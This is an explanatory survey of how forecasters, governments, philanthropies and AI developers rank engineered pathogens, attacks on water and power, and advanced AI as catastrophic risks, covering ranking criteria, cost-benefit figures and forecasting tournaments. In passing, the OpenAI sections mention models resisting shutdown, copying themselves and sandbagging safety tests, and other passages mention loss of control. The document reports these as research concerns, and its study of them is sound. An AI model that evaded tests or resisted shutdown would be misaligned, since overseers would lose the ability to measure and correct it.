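# How experts and the public rank engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and advanced AI as catastrophic risks

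## The three threats and why they are hard to compare

Engineered pathogens, attacks on critical infrastructure and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are human-made dangers that often appear together on lists of possible catastrophes. Researchers use "global catastrophic risk" as a loose term for anything that could seriously damage human well-being across the world. They reserve "existential risk" for events that would end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. Governments, forecasters and pollsters have all tried to rank such dangers, and their rankings differ. Some of the disagreement is about how likely each disaster is, but much of it comes from different choices about what belongs in each category and how large a disaster has to be before it counts.

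### How each threat could do harm on a large scale

An engineered pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other disease agent that someone has deliberately altered or built. Many of the tools for making one come from synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts or organisms, which includes making DNA to order. Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once and in one place, a contagious disease passes from person to person, so a small release can grow into a pandemic. Even the people who released it cannot recall it.

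In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters spent about five months debating long-run dangers. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, found that many of them doubted states or terrorists would use an engineered pathogen, because they could not aim it. Others replied that a government without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, and that a group trying to kill everyone would not need to aim it. The forecasters also disagreed about how hard it is to make a pathogen both deadly and contagious enough. Most expected medicine to keep improving, though several thought that making a dangerous pathogen would stay easier than defending against it.

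Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, here mainly the water supply and the power grid. Unlike a pathogen, an outage does not reproduce, and the direct effects of an attack usually stop near the edge of the grid or the area the water utility serves. The larger harm comes from the failure of other systems that depend on the broken one. Water pumps need electricity, hospitals can run on generators only until the fuel runs out, fuel deliveries need working pumps and roads, and repair crews need telephones to find out where to go.

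According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might grow into civilizational ones, a local problem becomes systemic only when links between sectors spread its effects and the available barriers fail to contain them. Those barriers include spare equipment, alternative suppliers, emergency services and fallback procedures, so a connection between two systems does not show that a failure in one will bring down the other. The size of an infrastructure disaster therefore probably depends less on the attack than on how long the outage lasts and how many places lose service at once, because help normally comes from places that still have power.

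Finally, advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or beyond the current frontier. People can misuse such a system, for instance to plan an attack. It can also make an error in a job that people rely on it to do, or its operators can lose control of it, meaning that it acts against their intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes models that succeed at something people do not want from models that fail at something people do want. Misuse and loss of control become more dangerous as systems become more capable, but even a less capable system can make a dangerous error if people trust it too much.

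This three-way division is one of many. Chin collects about a dozen schemes from earlier work and considers the choice of categories fairly subjective. One scheme uses misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, while another uses malicious use, AI race, organizational risk and rogue AI. AI risks also differ in speed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event does the damage, from accumulative ones, in which smaller failures build up. In the accumulative case, a disturbance spreads through a network, compounds, and finally tips the whole system into a different state. A bug in one AI model could set off failures in other systems that depend on it, much as a power cut stops water pumps.

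### Hazard, target and amplifier

The three threats are hard to compare because they are different kinds of things. A pathogen is what safety engineers call a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. A power grid is mostly a target, which a storm, a saboteur or a software fault can damage. Ranking engineered pathogens against attacks on infrastructure therefore means comparing a threat defined by its weapon with one defined by its target. AI can be a hazard in its own right, but it can also be an amplifier that makes one of the other dangers more likely or more severe.

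This effect appears in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report requested by the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Engineered pathogens have no separate entry because the pandemic category includes both natural pandemics and those produced by synthetic biology. Infrastructure has no separate entry either, but the chapter on AI includes the disruption of critical infrastructure as one way AI could do damage, alongside nuclear war and pandemics. The lack of a separate entry therefore does not mean that the report rated a threat as low.

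### Counting a pandemic that began with AI help

If a small group used an AI system to help make a pathogen that it then released, causing a pandemic, the event could be counted as either a biological disaster or an AI disaster.

In Chin's scheme the AI model is the hazard, the release of the pathogen is the event, and the deaths are the consequence. A public health agency would more naturally call the pathogen the hazard and treat the AI model as part of how it came about, since the agency can stock vaccines but cannot change a model. Chin concedes that the choice is somewhat subjective because a model's biological capabilities can serve medical research or help someone make a weapon. Starting from the model does fit the way AI developers already test for dangerous capabilities. If developers and health agencies each start from the point where they can act, developers will attribute the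 deaths to AI and health agencies will attribute the same deaths to engineered pathogens.

In the 2022 tournament, extinction counted as "due to AI" if AI was its direct or proximate cause, according to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study that reused the tournament's definition. This included events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the year before. The tournament also asked separately about engineered pathogens. If a pandemic made possible by AI help within the past year wiped out humanity, a forecaster would have had to count it in both answers. If the AI help had come two years before the pathogen's release, the "but for" clause might not have covered it, and the pandemic would then have counted only as a biological event.

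Some of the tournament's questions covered the use of biological weapons by states or by non-state actors, which the organisers defined as individuals, groups or organizations without official ties to a government. An AI system that released a pathogen on its own initiative might be neither, so the attack might not count under those questions. Williams offers this as one possible reason why the experts saw more danger from pathogens overall than the superforecasters did (people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts), even though the two groups roughly agreed about the specific routes that the questions described.

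Whether biology or AI ranks higher can depend on how AI-assisted pathogens are classified, even when the underlying estimates stay the same. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe is 2% from a pathogen engineered without AI help, 2% from one engineered with AI help, and 1% from AI without any pathogen, and no two of these happen together. If the AI-assisted pathogen counts as biology, biology leads by 4% to 1%. If it counts as AI, AI leads by 3% to 2%. If it counts as both, biology leads by 4% to 3%, but adding the two figures gives 7% when the true total is 5%.

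Attacks on infrastructure are also hard to classify. A blackout that follows an AI-assisted computer intrusion could count as an infrastructure attack, an AI risk, or "cyber offense", which Chin lists as a separate catastrophic AI risk.

### Four sizes of disaster

The ranking also depends on the size of disaster chosen. Studies that compare these threats repeatedly use four thresholds. The lowest is a national emergency, an event too big for a country's ordinary services. Next is a disaster that causes one million deaths or 100 billion dollars of loss, then one that kills 10% of humanity, then extinction. The table gives a rough judgement of which threats could plausibly reach each level, but doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so.

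| Size of disaster | Engineered pathogen | Attack on water or power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One million deaths or 100 billion dollars of loss | Yes | The money, yes; the deaths, only in a very long and wide outage | Yes, alone or through the other two |
| 10% of humanity | Yes | Hardly, by itself | Possible, but disputed |
| Extinction | Very hard, not excluded | No | Very hard, not excluded |

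Covid-19 killed several million people by official counts, so a disease can pass the million mark, and an engineered one would only have to match what has already happened. For infrastructure, it matters a great deal that either deaths or dollar losses can meet the threshold. One million deaths and 100 billion dollars are equivalent only if a life is valued at 100,000 dollars. A long blackout across an industrial region could reach the dollar threshold while killing comparatively few people. An infrastructure attack would reach a million deaths only if water, food and medicine all failed together for a large population for weeks or months, and outside relief failed too.

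The tournament's organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Today that means about 800 million people, or 800 times the million-death mark. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 3–6% of the world's population and would not qualify. The Black Death may have killed around 10%. Disease is therefore the only one of the three threats with a historical precedent near this scale, though those pandemics were natural. An attack on water or power would have to cause lasting failures on several continents at once, and anything able to do that, such as a major war or an out-of-control AI system, would probably be counted as the cause instead. The case for AI rests on systems whose abilities and behaviour experts still argue about.

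There is another gap between this level and extinction. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. A plague that killed 99% of people would leave around 80 million survivors, so it would fall in the same category as one that killed 10%. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, includes engineered biology and AI among the new technologies that could pose a threat of extinction. A RAND scientist writes in Scientific American that he, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They considered nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change as possible means, and concluded that it would be very hard, though they did not rule it out. Their method also brings back the counting problem, because one of the main ways AI could cause extinction is through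 a pathogen.

Some outcomes cannot be measured in deaths. Chin counts either several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order as catastrophic, and such a disruption can happen without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a gradual and permanent loss of human power need not begin with any local incident. Such a loss would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, but a forecaster who counted only deaths would miss it. Risk analysts can combine events of different sizes into one figure for expected harm by multiplying each event's probability by the harm it would do, but they still have to decide how to treat harms other than deaths.

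### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* brought the comparison to a wide public on May 30, 2023. The center called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers said they kept the statement short to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many others took those risks seriously.

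The AI extinction statement is about priority and gives no estimate of risk, so someone could sign it while thinking AI ten times less dangerous than nuclear war, or ten times more. Yet on the day of its release, it was already being presented as a claim that the risks were equally large. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune (2023) reported that experts saw threats to humanity's survival "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics.

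Some critics of the sentence, including Human Rights Watch, said that scientists should deal with the known harms of AI instead of speculative future ones. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected to warnings from people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies concerned. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied in effect that societies can manage several risks at once.

The sentence does not mention water supplies or power grids. It mentions pandemics, which can be natural, but not engineered pathogens specifically. Leaving out infrastructure does not show that the signatories thought attacks on it unimportant, because the words "such as" leave the list open, and Hendrycks named cyberattacks among the important and urgent risks from AI. But the sentence was about extinction, which an attack on a power grid could not plausibly cause.

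## The criteria by which risks are ranked

The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but doesn't explain why. Ranking dangers requires a criterion, which is a rule for ordering them using what is known about each. Some criteria are based only on how likely a disaster is. Others also include how many people it would kill, whether the survivors could recover, or how much extra money would help. People who agree on all the facts can still rank dangers differently if they use different criteria.

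Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5% chance of an infrastructure attack that kills 2,000 people, a 0.1% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 20 million, and a 0.02% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million, about a tenth of humanity. Suppose also that spending a fixed sum on one threat would cut the risk of the infrastructure attack by 20%, of the pandemic by 1%, or of the AI catastrophe by 0.05%. The last column of the table uses a tenth of the original probability for the AI catastrophe and keeps the other figures the same.

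| Invented figures | Infrastructure attack | Engineered pandemic | AI catastrophe | AI catastrophe, a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 5% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Deaths if it happens | 2,000 | 20 million | 800 million | 800 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| Chance of a million deaths or more | None | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Cut in the risk from the same sum | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
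| Expected deaths averted a year | 20 | 200 | 80 | 8 |

### Likelihood, expected harm and thresholds

Ranking by likelihood puts the infrastructure attack first and AI last. Emergency planners give likelihood considerable weight because they must decide what to prepare for next year, and governments rate it alongside impact. It is also the criterion with the most evidence behind it. Attacks on power lines and water systems happen often enough to count, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. But likelihood depends on how the analyst words the event. "Any attack on a substation" is far more likely than "an attack that kills 2,000 people", so a loosely worded risk can move up the ranking even when the actual danger hasn't changed.

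Ranking by expected harm, or probability times harm, reverses the order in the example, with 160,000 expected deaths a year from AI, 20,000 from the pandemic and 100 from the infrastructure attack. Economists and many philanthropists prefer this criterion because it counts a death the same whichever disaster causes it. It favours rare, enormous dangers, whose probabilities people know least about. The example gives AI a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000, and AI stays ahead of the pandemic only while that figure is above 1 in 40,000. An estimate ten times lower, 1 in 50,000, would put the pandemic first, and a few decades of observation would not be enough to tell which estimate was right.

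Forecasters often estimate the chance that a disaster will pass some fixed size. In the example, only the pandemic and the AI catastrophe can kill a million people, and the pandemic ranks first because it is five times as likely. This order stays the same even if the AI probability is divided by ten, but it changes with the threshold. The infrastructure attack ranks first at 1,000 deaths, and only the AI catastrophe can kill a tenth of humanity. Real thresholds vary even more widely. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, while the AI company OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of deaths.

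### Irreversibility

People who study existential risk care most about whether humanity could ever recover from a disaster. Shulman and Thornley point out that this standard excludes any disaster that humanity eventually recovers from, even if that takes many thousands of years. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 0.1%.

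When risks are ranked by whether humanity could recover, attacks on infrastructure come last, since engineers can rebuild a grid. A pathogen meets this criterion for catastrophe only if it kills nearly everyone or leaves too few people to start again. AI tends to come first, because it could in theory do permanent damage without killing most people. Humans might never regain control of a system that escaped it, and a government that used AI to watch and police everyone might become impossible to remove.

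Regulators apply the criterion of irreversibility less strictly than existential-risk researchers do. According to Chin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as one of several attributes for selecting risks, alongside others such as high speed and a tendency to compound or cascade. Power and water failures can cascade very quickly, so a regulator who gave speed and cascading heavy weight could rank infrastructure much higher than an existential-risk researcher would.

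### Neglectedness and tractability

All of these criteria rank the dangers themselves, but someone deciding where to work or give money also needs to know what extra effort would achieve. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, looks for problems that are large in scale, neglected and solvable. Todd explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person can have the greatest impact by working on such problems. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, uses the same factors but calls them importance, neglectedness and tractability.

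The factors multiply together:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share of the problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase that one dollar buys)

The three terms are scale, solvability and neglectedness. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, solvability is the percentage of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. That might be 10% to 100% for a problem where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars doubles the budget of a field that spends a million a year but adds only 0.1% to the budget of a field that spends a billion. Analysts usually score each factor on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples, and then add the scores, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three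 factor framework for focus area selection* describes. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so an error of one step on any factor makes the result wrong by the multiple that step stands for.

In the invented example, solvability and neglectedness together determine how much the same sum reduces each risk. Spare transformers are a well-understood remedy, so the infrastructure risk falls by 20%, but that averts only 20 expected deaths a year. The AI risk falls by just 0.05%, but it is so large that this averts 80. The pandemic ranks first, with 200 averted, because it is fairly large and fairly tractable. The ranking is sensitive to the estimates for AI. If the money cut the AI risk by a little over 0.125% instead, AI would rank first. If the AI catastrophe were only a tenth as likely as assumed, the money would avert 8 expected deaths a year, and AI would rank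 below infrastructure.

The neglectedness criterion usually lowers the rank of attacks on infrastructure, because power companies and water utilities already have commercial and legal reasons to keep the supply running. It raises the rank of engineered pandemics when they are compared with better-funded causes. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* calls them far more neglected than climate change, which it says receives over ten times the investment.

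Neglectedness is a rough guide, however. A field may be small because people tried hard and failed. Some measures also work only on a large scale, such as a disease-monitoring network that misses outbreaks until it covers most major airports. The second million dollars spent on such a measure could do more good than the first. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds personal fit as a fourth factor. This is sensible for one person's career, but it means that a virologist and a programmer could correctly rank the same threats differently.

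### Cost-benefit analysis

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. They estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, for example from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was 11.8 million dollars.

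Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They list measures that they expect to cost the US government less than 400 billion dollars over ten years, and assume these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population of fewer than 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in one is at least 5 in 9. Across 330 million Americans, the measures would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At 7 million dollars a life, the low end of the department's range, that is worth 1.27 trillion dollars.

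Because the money is spent at the start and the benefit comes later, they also discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. This leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. Their argument doesn't depend on valuing future generations, since about 80% of the years of American life saved would go to people already alive.

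The calculation supports spending on all three dangers together and does not rank them. Pandemic measures account for about 300 billion of the roughly 320 billion dollars itemised, while AI safety and governance gets up to 10 billion, even though the calculation uses estimates from Ord that put the existential risk from AI at more than three times the risk from engineered pandemics. Vaccines, protective equipment and a national system for finding new pathogens in wastewater cost far more than AI safety research. At the same value per life, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000, while the pandemic spending would have to lower it by about 1 in 2,200.

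Pandemic measures make up for some of this by also helping against smaller outbreaks. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to 32 billion dollars a year, more than the proposed measures cost. The case for spending on AI can't draw on a similar past disaster and has to rely on forecasts of something new. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

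Cost-benefit analysis can even rank infrastructure attacks first, depending on whose deaths are counted. Suppose the infrastructure attack in the invented example takes place in the United States, while the pandemic and the AI catastrophe kill people evenly around the world. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so an agency that counted only American deaths would find that the same sum averts 20 deaths from infrastructure attacks, about 8 from pandemics and about 3 from AI. Shulman and Thornley think there is a good case for counting foreigners as well, which would rank the pandemic first again.

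### OpenAI's tests for which dangers to track

An AI developer has to decide which of its models' abilities to watch. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company sets five tests and follows an ability most closely only if the resulting risk passes all of them:

1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of the ability that closely track the potential for that harm.
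3. Severe: a plausible scenario leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost or by that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

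OpenAI tracks three groups of abilities that passed its tests: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the system itself. It puts some other abilities on a research list because it does not think they meet the tests yet. The tests do not rank the tracked dangers, although the company prioritizes biological evaluations over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more harm.

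These tests apply very differently to the three threats. The "net new" test excludes a gunman's attack on a substation and a pathogen made without AI, however many people they might kill. Attacks on infrastructure count mainly when they are cyberattacks, and OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks includes models that could hack industrial systems. A blackout can pass the last test even though engineers can repair the grid, because the test requires harm to be immediate or irremediable, but not necessarily both.

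Loss of control is harder to assess against the "measurable" test. OpenAI's research list includes a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, and the company said in 2025 that its threat models for these abilities were not yet mature enough. A serious danger could therefore be left off the main list because nobody knows how to test for it. The research list partly addresses this problem, since it is meant to lead to better tests. OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour when a model reaches a high level in any tracked category.

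The 2025 wording still appears to be in force, though probably not for long. OpenAI promised to change the framework and said it needed a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite as already under way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version on September 1, when the company announced its first model at the highest cyber level. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a new version.

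OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Loss of control and manipulation each have their own place on this main list, even though OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. OpenAI keeps two lists of serious AI dangers because regulators and its own safety staff apply different criteria.

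### Risk matrices and attackers who adapt

Many organisations rank risks on a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He found that the ratings can be worse than random when frequent events do little harm and rare events do a lot, as is the case with the three threats in the invented example.

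Suppose the top band for likelihood is "more than 1% a year" and the top band for impact is "more than 1,000 deaths". An infrastructure attack that would kill 2,000 people gets the highest rating on both. An AI catastrophe that would kill 800 million people gets the same rating for impact but a much lower one for likelihood, so it ranks below the infrastructure attack even though its expected death toll is 1,600 times as high.

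People who use matrices reply that they need a quick way to sort a long list and start a discussion, and that a matrix is easier to explain than a set of probability curves. Bands that rise by multiples of ten avoid some of the problems, and Cox himself worked out rules for colouring the boxes that prevent the worst reversals. But even a well-designed matrix leaves many risks tied, so it is more useful for separating large risks from small ones than for ranking the large ones.

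Cox made a different criticism, that the formula US security agencies used for terrorism ignores how attackers respond to defenses. The formula calculates risk as threat (the chance that someone attempts an attack) times vulnerability (the chance that the attempt succeeds) times consequence (the harm if it does). A 10% chance of an attempt in a given year, a 50% chance of success and 2,000 deaths give 100 expected deaths a year. If a power company strengthens its substations and cuts the chance of success to 5%, the formula gives 10. But if the attackers notice and choose an unprotected water plant where they could kill just as many people, the expected toll is still 100 deaths a year.

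The error can also go the other way, since visible defences may persuade attackers to give up. Either way, the chance of an attempt depends on the defences, so an analyst who treats the two as separate will get the wrong answer. Attackers also look for targets that are both weak and important, so multiplying an average vulnerability by an average consequence can badly understate the danger. Cox favoured models in which the defender moves first, the attacker responds, and the analyst looks for the defence against which the attacker's best response does the least harm.

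Defenders of the simpler formula usually argue that real attackers have habits, limited skills and poor information, so an analyst who assumes a brilliant enemy may spend money guarding against attacks that nobody will try. That is a fair point about much of terrorism, and accidents do not adapt at all. Cox's objection matters more for a state with a biological weapons programme. It could also apply to AI systems themselves. OpenAI's research list includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. If a model can do this, its measured danger depends partly on how testers measure it.

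### Tiny chances of vast harm

Expected harm works poorly as a criterion when the possible harm is almost unlimited. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), estimates that Earth could support at least 10 million billion future human lives. If extinction means losing all of them, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is an expected loss of 10 million lives, about sixty times the expected toll of the AI catastrophe in the example. Describing a remotely possible route to extinction is then enough to rank it above any lesser catastrophe, and attacks on infrastructure can never come first.

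Shulman and Thornley agree that this reasoning goes too far as a guide for governments. A government that accepted it might pay researchers large salaries to stay out of slightly risky fields, keep people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe, and fund all this by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would not keep such a government in office. Shulman and Thornley would instead limit spending to what citizens are willing to pay, and they argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

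The probabilities in question are also probably not tiny. Ord puts the risk over the coming century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. If these estimates are even roughly right, concern for people alive today is enough to justify action. The problem is more serious for someone who thinks the true figures are thousands of times lower but still wants to put AI first because the future is so large.

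Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a cut-off, but an analyst could then dismiss a 1% risk by dividing it into a thousand scenarios that each fall below the cut-off. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that refusing to let small chances of enormous outcomes decide a question also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Philosophers haven't agreed on a general solution, so it seems wise to check whether a ranking holds when future generations are left out. The invented example counts only immediate deaths, and AI still has the highest expected harm at the original probability.

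### Ranking measures instead of threats

Some people would rank particular measures, such as vaccine research, spare transformers or safety tests, rather than the threats themselves. Their reason is that governments and donors pay for such measures and cannot buy a reduction in "AI risk" directly. Cost-benefit analysis works this way, so a smaller danger with a cheap remedy gets funded even when a larger one gets nothing because it has no affordable remedy.

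This also avoids much of the argument about categories. If a company that sells made-to-order DNA checks its orders for dangerous sequences, it may stop a pathogen whether or not AI helped design it. The check is equally valuable whether the deaths it prevents would have counted as biological or as AI deaths. Backup power for hospitals is useful in a storm, after sabotage, and during a cyberattack by an AI system. A ranking by threat would divide the benefits of backup power among several entries and might make it look less valuable than it is.

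People often know even less about what a measure will achieve than about the danger it addresses. Shulman and Thornley support their 0.1-point reduction by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, differing only in what we are uncertain about, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The resulting figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and experts disagree about the likely effects of some of the nuclear measures on Shulman and Thornley's list. It is probably best to use a threat ranking to decide where to look for good measures, and then to allocate money according to the merits of the measures themselves.

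### Four positions on which threat comes first

80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI systems first, followed by extreme concentration of power and then engineered pandemics, according to a copy of its list that Small Wars Journal republished in January (2026). The organisation moved to a single ranking in 2025 (80,000 Hours, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* explains that AI and catastrophic pandemics have been at the top since 2016, but that AI now seems more urgent because artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, might arrive within a decade.

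This order depends heavily on the weight given to irreversibility. A dictator who used AI to stay in power forever might kill relatively few people, so a ranking by expected deaths would not put that danger second. The order also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and how much a few more people could do to reduce the risk. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely, or that extra researchers would make no difference, has good reason to put pandemics first even under the same method.

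Bill Gates has made the best-known case for ranking biological risks first. In a 2015 talk he said that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be an infectious virus rather than a war. Two years later he warned that terrorists could engineer one, and in 2023 he called the risks of AI real but manageable. The main argument for ranking biological risks first is that diseases have already killed millions of people, so the ranking depends less on assumptions about technology that does not yet exist. Many measures against engineered pathogens would also help against natural outbreaks. The argument is weaker for extinction, because past pandemics offer little guidance about it.

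Few people seem to put infrastructure first on every criterion. The astronomer Martin Rees, who signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, said at the time that he worried less about a superintelligent takeover than about depending too much on large interconnected systems, whose failures could spread through power grids and the internet. But Rees has also warned for years about engineered pathogens. Peter Vincent Pry, who worked for a US congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can destroy electrical equipment), told Congress in 2015 that a year-long nationwide blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans.

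Pry's figure assumes that the whole grid stays down and almost no outside help arrives, so it is a poor guide to ordinary attacks. Even under those assumptions, it comes to about 4% of humanity. The better argument for infrastructure is that attacks on it are likely, the remedies are familiar, and a national government has a special duty to its own citizens. By those criteria, a government can reasonably rank it first without claiming that it threatens civilisation.

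Others object to giving AI a separate place in the ranking at all. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), argue that existing kinds of AI could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by changing the balance of power between states or weakening people's access to reliable information. On this view, asking whether AI is more dangerous than a pandemic compares a possible cause with one of its possible effects.

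Listing AI and engineered pathogens separately counts AI-assisted pathogens twice. This double counting carries over into budgets, where a health ministry and an AI regulator could both claim to be saving the same lives. Treating AI only as an amplifier of other risks avoids this, but it leaves out the possibility that an AI system could seize control without using a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously still needs to list AI separately.

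## Forecasts that put probabilities on each threat

Ranking dangers by likelihood or expected harm requires a probability for each one. For disasters that have never happened, these probabilities come from people's judgement, and researchers have collected such estimates in several ways since 2008.

### The first estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported an early, informal attempt in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. They asked people at a conference in Oxford to guess the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median estimates for at least a million deaths were 30% for an engineered pandemic and 10% for superintelligent AI. For at least a billion deaths, they were 10% and 5%. The order reversed for extinction, with 2% for the pandemic and 5% for AI.

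Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results cautiously. They excluded blank answers, which would have raised the medians if some respondents left a box empty because they thought the chance was zero, as they may have done. The list of dangers is also dated. Weapons built with molecular nanotechnology tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction, yet the organisers of the largest later study did not include nanotechnology among their main human-made risks. Attacks on infrastructure were not listed separately, though some respondents added electromagnetic pulses and high-tech attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems.

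The best-known individual estimates are Toby Ord's, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 6 from all causes together, so AI made up more than half of the total. These are one philosopher's considered guesses. They also cover catastrophes other than extinction, which probably raises the estimate for AI more than the one for pathogens.

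### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to estimate these probabilities more carefully. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first worked alone, writing down probabilities and their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams, and each team wrote a shared page with the strongest argument for its median forecast and the cases for a higher and a lower figure. By the final stage, everyone had been able to read other people's forecasts and try to change those people's minds.

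The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and closer predictions scored higher. The hope is that people who can predict others' views have understood the arguments, and there is some evidence that they also do better on short-run questions. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons.

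Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, found that people who were good at predicting others' forecasts (those with high reciprocal scores) gave lower estimates of risk. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, but the median among the five AI experts with the best scores was 3%. This is limited evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate. Superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

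The organisers kept questions about the worst pathogens out of the main tournament because they worried that a debate about how to kill a tenth of humanity with a virus might produce dangerous ideas. Forecasters instead answered those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. The pathogen figures therefore don't reflect months of debate, as the AI figures do.

### What the forecasters predicted

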